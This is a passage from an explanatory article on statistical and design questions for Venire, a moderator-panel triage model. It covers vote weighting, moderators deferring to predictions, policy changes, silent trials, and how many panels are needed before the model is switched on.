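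The average overstates the majority because a unanimous pair never gets the third vote that might have moderated it. Counting all the pairs of votes on each panel makes the error worse, since in a 2–1 panel only two of the three pairs conflict:

| What the team calculates | From all votes | From the first two votes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average removal share | 0.832 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.213 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

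The first two votes on a random panel avoid this problem because the system collects them whatever they turn out to be. If a pop-up triggered the panel, even these votes need the weights described above.

Treating every vote as a separate training example removes most of the distortion. If every comment has *p* = 0.8, exactly 80% of the votes are for removal. A smaller error remains when the model cannot distinguish contested comments from clear ones. If half of a group has *p* = 1 and the other half has *p* = 0.5, the average *p* is 0.75. But the contested half receives more third votes, so 72% of all votes are for removal.

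Alternatively, random panels could always collect three votes. Of the 40 random panels in the weekly example, about 36 would otherwise stop at two, so this would add about 36 votes a week. Venire's interface already collects a fixed number of votes per panel.

### Moderators who see the prediction

Venire hides colleagues' votes, but a moderator can open a chart showing how the model predicts they will vote. If moderators follow those predictions, retraining on their decisions trains the model on its own output.

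Suppose 60% of a team would remove a certain kind of comment, but the model wrongly predicts that most would approve it. If a quarter of voters follow the chart and the rest decide for themselves, removals make up 0.75 × 60% = 45% of the votes. A model retrained on these votes will again predict that most would approve the comment. It will also pass a test on held-out votes, since the same chart influenced them. Without that influence, the votes would have corrected the error.

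Crowdworkers are known to follow suggestions of this kind. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people gave more than 7,000 answers to subjective questions. Some people saw a language model's proposed label before answering. They adopted many of the suggestions, which moved the overall distribution of answers towards the model's, and they became more confident but no faster. When the researchers used these influenced answers to grade the model, it scored much higher than it did against answers from people who had seen no suggestions.

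Experienced moderators might be harder to sway, and Venire's chart predicts what colleagues would do without recommending a decision. The six moderators who tried the system mostly described using it to decide whether to call a panel. Five said the predictions influenced that choice, typically when the predictions differed from their own view, and four said they could be persuaded not to call a panel when the predictions matched it. Three said the predictions did not change whether they preferred to remove or approve a comment. Two tried to decide before looking at the predictions.

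Koshy and colleagues conclude that moderators generally did not defer to the model, but some of their interviews contain evidence of deference. One participant said that when they were unsure and the model seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". Four found the predictions useful for learning the subreddit's norms, and one of them called the model "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". Learning the norms this way is valuable for new recruits, but they will then tend to vote as the model predicts.

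People are also bad at recognising what influences their judgement, and Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been biased without realising it. Each participant used the tool for only about 20 minutes, and nobody compared their decisions with decisions made without it. The participants rarely saw the pop-ups, so the study provides even less evidence about how those affect votes.

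A team can prevent much of the problem by showing the chart only after a moderator has entered a decision, which is when the pop-ups already appear. The system should save the original decision as the first vote, even if the moderator then changes it. To measure the influence, the team could show the chart before the vote on a random half of cases and hide it on the other half. With 200 first votes in each half, the team could estimate, to within about nine percentage points, how much more often moderators agree with a prediction when they can see it.

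Hiding the chart does not remove its effect on which cases go to a panel. If a moderator and the model make the same mistake, their agreement is a reason not to start a panel, so panels on flagged cases will seldom reveal the error. The random draw is then the main way to find it.

### When the rule or the team changes

Panels are supposed to change how a team moderates, and three of the moderators interviewed before Venire was built expected that discovering disagreements would change policy. If a panel splits over the Marxist comment, the team may decide that political labels are not insults. The votes that prompted the decision then become misleading training data.

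Suppose the training data contains 900 votes on such comments from before the decision, half of them removals, and 100 from afterwards, five of them removals. Overall, the removal share is 0.455 and the disagreement score is almost 0.50. Under the new policy, the share is 0.05 and the score should be about 0.10. So the model would keep recommending panels on a question that the team has settled.

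Each vote therefore needs the version of the rule attached. Pinterest keeps versions of its policies and periodically relabels old samples so that its figures remain comparable. A volunteer team can't relabel everything, but it could drop the old votes on the affected kind of comment, or ask moderators to decide a few dozen of those comments again. The newest random panels should go into the test set, because a model that does well on last year's cases may be predicting a policy that has since changed.

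Venire's design has an advantage over a model trained on majority votes when moderators leave. If ten of 20 moderators would remove a comment and five of those ten quit, the removal share falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The team can account for this by leaving the five out when it calculates *M* and *D*, while still using their past decisions to train the model's understanding of language. A majority vote from the old team can't be updated this way. The team should also leave new moderators out of both scores until they have decided enough cases.

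The random draw also shows whether a policy change has worked. Suppose that after the team clarifies the rule, moderators flag only 100 cases a week and still disagree on 40% of them, but disagree on only 6% of the other 900. The flagged panels alone would show no improvement, but the weighted estimate would fall from 16% to about 9%. Ten weeks of draws before and after the change would be enough to detect the difference.

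## When to switch the model on

A new panel system starts with an ordinary log and no panel votes. From the first day, the team can show moderators the log-trained model's recommendations, record them without showing them, or leave the model off. Koshy and colleagues suggest that the model could stay off "until enough human-flagged panel decisions have been made", but they do not say how many would be enough.

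### The case for waiting

A weak model wastes votes on comments that moderators would agree about anyway. In the Rule 2 experiment, raters had split on 39% of the test comments, but they had agreed on about half of the comments that the rater-blind model flagged. If moderators split on only 20% of a team's queue, and the model's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about seven in ten flags would be needless. When Venire's developers interviewed eight moderators at the start, three worried about false flags.

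Moderators may also be unwilling to retry a tool that has wasted their time. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found that many still use older versions of Reddit's interface or ignore new features. Reddit is cautious about its own tools. Horne reports that the company does not consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web (2026), Reddit has also promised not to change current enforcement workflows until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

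Finally, the model's early recommendations affect which cases get panels and may influence panelists' votes, so a poor model can degrade the data needed to improve it.

### The case against waiting

Inconsistent decisions continue while the model is off. Suppose a community decides 50 cases a week, and two random moderators would disagree on 20% of them. Between 11% and 20% of individual decisions would go against the team's majority, depending on how the disagreement is spread across cases. That is roughly 280 to 500 decisions over 50 weeks. Even the weaker of Venire's two experimental models allocated panels better than chance, so a similar model could have caught some of these decisions.

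Waiting also depends on moderators flagging their own doubtful calls. Four of the eight interviewees thought panels might go unused. Two of those four doubted that moderators have enough self-awareness. One of the two said "it takes a certain level of person" to admit that a decision may not have been the best, and the other suggested that the model should require panels instead of recommending them.

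The six moderators who later tried Venire started panels, but they were role-playing as new recruits, who have little pride at stake, and most of them also took the model's predictions as a prompt, which they wouldn't have with the model off. A moderator's doubt is also an unreliable sign of disagreement. A moderator who is certain that "Marxist" is harmless has no reason to flag the comment, even if most colleagues would remove it. A team that waits for moderators to flag cases for panels may therefore wait a long time and still learn little about the disagreements that nobody suspects.

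### Running the model unseen

Hospitals often test a model on live cases before anyone acts on its predictions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this "silent" evaluation as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one such test, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital over six months and clinicians could not see the predictions.

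Such trials can reveal failures that tests on past data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

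The usual drop is probably smaller. In *DEPLOYR*, 12 models that made predictions about laboratory tests generally scored several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records. One possible reason is that the records included some information that was not yet available when the models had to make their predictions. *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final launch decision on the silent trial.

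A moderation model could easily have the same problem. If developers download old threads for training, the text will include replies posted after the moderator's decision, which a live model would not have. Horne notes that Rules Hub lets moderators try a rule on old posts before they enable it. This is a useful first check, but it can't show how the tool will handle future arguments.

A silent triage model needs random panels to check its predictions, because a moderation team learns whether colleagues disagree only by asking them. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns how long each patient stayed, whether or not anyone used the prediction. Outcomes could also be observed without using the predictions in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), where a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. Officials continued to allocate rental assistance in the usual way, and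 over the next year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, in line with the precision of about 20% that the researchers had expected.

| | Recommendations from day one | Unseen, with random panels | Off, with human flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra panels | As many as the model triggers | A share that the team chooses | None |
| Predictions can sway votes | Yes | No | No |
| Finds disagreements nobody suspected | Some | Only in the random draw | Rarely |
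| Shows how well the model works | Only with random panels added | Yes | No |

Hiding the model's output from moderators while panels review randomly chosen cases avoids the main risks of an early launch and does not rely on moderators to doubt themselves. However, most of the inconsistency remains during the trial, and the panels mostly review easy cases. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how long the trial lasts.

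In 2026, Wikipedia's developers gave Automoderator, a tool that reverts likely vandalism, a mode that logs the reverts it would make instead of making them. The plan appears in *Enable Automoderator to log reverts it would take instead of reverting*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' tracker. Any editor can read the log, which helps a community judge the tool but would let predictions influence votes on a panel. The log also omits edits that score below the current threshold, so a team cannot use it to see what a lower threshold would have caught. A triage team should store a score for every case and keep the scores hidden until the votes are in.

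Hiding them takes some care. When Italian Wikipedia tested the mode in May, log entries appeared in the watchlists of editors who followed the affected pages, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix duplicate log entries in Automoderator* (2026). Some decisions also produced two entries, which would distort any count based on the log.

### How many panels are enough?

The answer depends on what the team wants to know. To estimate a disagreement rate *d* to within a margin *w*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

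1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*w*²

random label pairs. For a rate of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246 pairs. A community with 50 cases a week and random panels on 10% of them collects five pairs a week, so it would wait about 50 weeks. Panels on flagged cases do not count towards the 246.

Testing how well a model ranks cases is harder. On the Rule 2 test set, where about 80 of the 200 comments were split, the model's AUROC was 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.04. A random sample of the same size from a queue with 20% disagreement would contain only about 40 split cases, which would raise the standard error to about 0.05. A team that rarely disagrees therefore needs a larger test set, because the small number of split cases limits the precision of the estimate.

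The table shows how many random pairs are needed to answer three questions, assuming a disagreement rate of 20%. For the last two questions, the number of pairs gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Question | Random pairs | 50 cases a week, 10% to panels | 1,000 cases a week, 5% to panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the disagreement rate, within five points? | 246 | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
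| Does a model with an AUROC of 0.63 beat guessing? | About 250 | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Is a model with 0.68 better than one with 0.63? | About 1,700 | Over six years | 34 weeks |

The last row assumes that both models score the same cases and that the errors in their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. More similar models would need fewer pairs.

For a large community, an unseen trial delays the launch by only a month or two. The team is not retraining the model yet, so it can use every random panel from this period for testing.

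### When more panels stop helping

These figures are for evaluation. No formula gives the number of panels needed for training, because that depends on how varied the comments are and how much the model has already learned from the log. The few hundred pairs that might correct *D* for broad groups of comments could be far too few to teach a network which kinds of sarcasm divide the team. Training can also use panels that moderators flagged, whereas the simplest fair test uses only random ones.

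A learning curve shows whether the model is still improving. The team trains copies of the log-trained model on progressively larger random subsets of its panels and tests each copy on the same held-out cases. It repeats this with several random draws and averages the results. Suppose it finds:

| Panels used for training | AUROC for disagreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.64 |
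| 800 | 0.65 |

Each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If this continues, the next 800 panels will add about 0.005, and the curve will level off near 0.66. Collecting more panels of the same kind would be a poor use of moderators' time, although giving the model the surrounding thread might still help. If the last doubling had added 0.04, it would make sense to continue.

With only 250 test pairs, a team could not reliably see the flattening in this example. All the copies are tested on the same cases, so some of the error cancels in comparisons between them, but a difference of 0.01 would still be too small to distinguish from noise. Repeating the training draws does not help, because the test cases stay the same. A small team can use the curve to spot large gains but not to decide exactly when to stop.

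### A switch-on rule fixed in advance

The team should switch the model on only if, with the same number of panels, it finds more disagreements than both random selection and the moderators' own flags. The team should measure this on random panels that it did not use for training. An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough, because moderators can already flag cases without a model.

Take the earlier queue of 1,000 cases a week, in which moderators flag 20% of cases and disagree on 40% of those, but on only 10% of the rest. After eight weeks, a 5% draw has produced 400 random panels with about 64 disagreements. Because the draw is secret, moderators flag these cases as they would any others, and they will have flagged about 80. The team therefore looks at the 80 cases to which the unseen model gave the highest scores. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 would do roughly as follows:

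| How the 80 cases are chosen | Disagreements found |
|---|---|
| At random | 13 |
| By the model | 21 |
| By moderators | 32 |

The model does better than chance, since 80 cases picked at random would contain 21 or more disagreements less than 1% of the time. But it does worse than the moderators, so its output stays hidden.

The moderators' lead is an assumption of the example. The crowdworkers in the Rule 2 experiment predicted splits only about as well as the model, so the moderators and the model could perform similarly in practice, and a small difference would be very hard to confirm. If 45% of the model's choices and 40% of the moderators' choices produced disagreements, and a quarter of the choices overlapped, the team would need about 5,700 random panels for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. It is more realistic to require that the model beat random selection by a statistically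 significant margin and find more disagreements than the moderators by any margin, although the second result may sometimes be luck.

A model that performs worse than moderators may still find cases they miss. In the homelessness trial, the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing system overlooked. A moderation team could let a similar model recommend panels only for cases that moderators haven't flagged, if it finds disagreements in more than 10% of the cases it picks, the rate expected from random selection. This test is easier than beating the moderators, but it fits how the system would work, because moderators can keep flagging cases after launch.

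The team should write the rule down before looking at any results. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation sets targets relative to standard practice before it develops a model. The rule should include the number of panels and the test date, because checking every week and launching at the first good result makes a pass by chance more likely. If a useless model has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, ten checks on accumulating data raise its chance of passing at least once to about 10%.

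It should also specify the model version. When Italian Wikipedia asked for Automoderator, a developer advised waiting for the multilingual model because that was the one the wiki's users had tested (Wikimedia Phabricator).

Choosing a fair human baseline is difficult. A draft evaluation plan on Wikimedia Phabricator proposes that at least 90% of Automoderator's reverts should be of actual vandalism. To compare this with human patrollers' accuracy, it suggests counting how often other people reverse the patrollers' reverts. That would probably overstate the patrollers' accuracy, for the same reason that a low reversal rate in a moderation log doesn't prove that a team agrees. Random panels avoid this problem by checking both the model and the moderators on the same cases.

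A model that passes the test can find disagreements, but moderators may not follow its advice. The homelessness researchers planned to follow their silent trial with a randomised one to find out whether rental assistance worked. A moderation team could similarly show moderators the model's recommendations on a random half of cases for the first few weeks and compare how many disagreements the panels find in each half.

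### Communities that may never have enough panels

A community with 50 cases a week could collect 246 pairs without waiting a year if its moderators gave second opinions on 246 random comments from the recent log. At a minute each, this would take just over four hours, or about 50 minutes per person for a team of five. Moderators couldn't learn this way which cases the first moderator would have flagged, but the second moderator could predict whether colleagues would agree, as the crowdworkers did. The old threads may also have changed, so the result is closer to a test on past data than to a silent trial.

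One of Venire's interviewees suggested bringing in panel members from a "sister community", which could help a team of two. However, outsiders' votes show how outsiders read the rule, so the team should not mix them with its own votes when it estimates *p*.

A small team may not need a triage model. If moderators disagree on 20% of cases, sending every case to a panel takes an average of 1.2 extra votes per case. For a team with 50 cases a week, that is 60 extra votes, or about an hour of work in total. A model like the one in the Rule 2 experiment would save at least 0.4 votes per case with nearly the same consistency. That is at least 20 votes, or 20 minutes, a week for this team, and at least 400 votes, or nearly seven hours, for a community with 1,000 cases a week.
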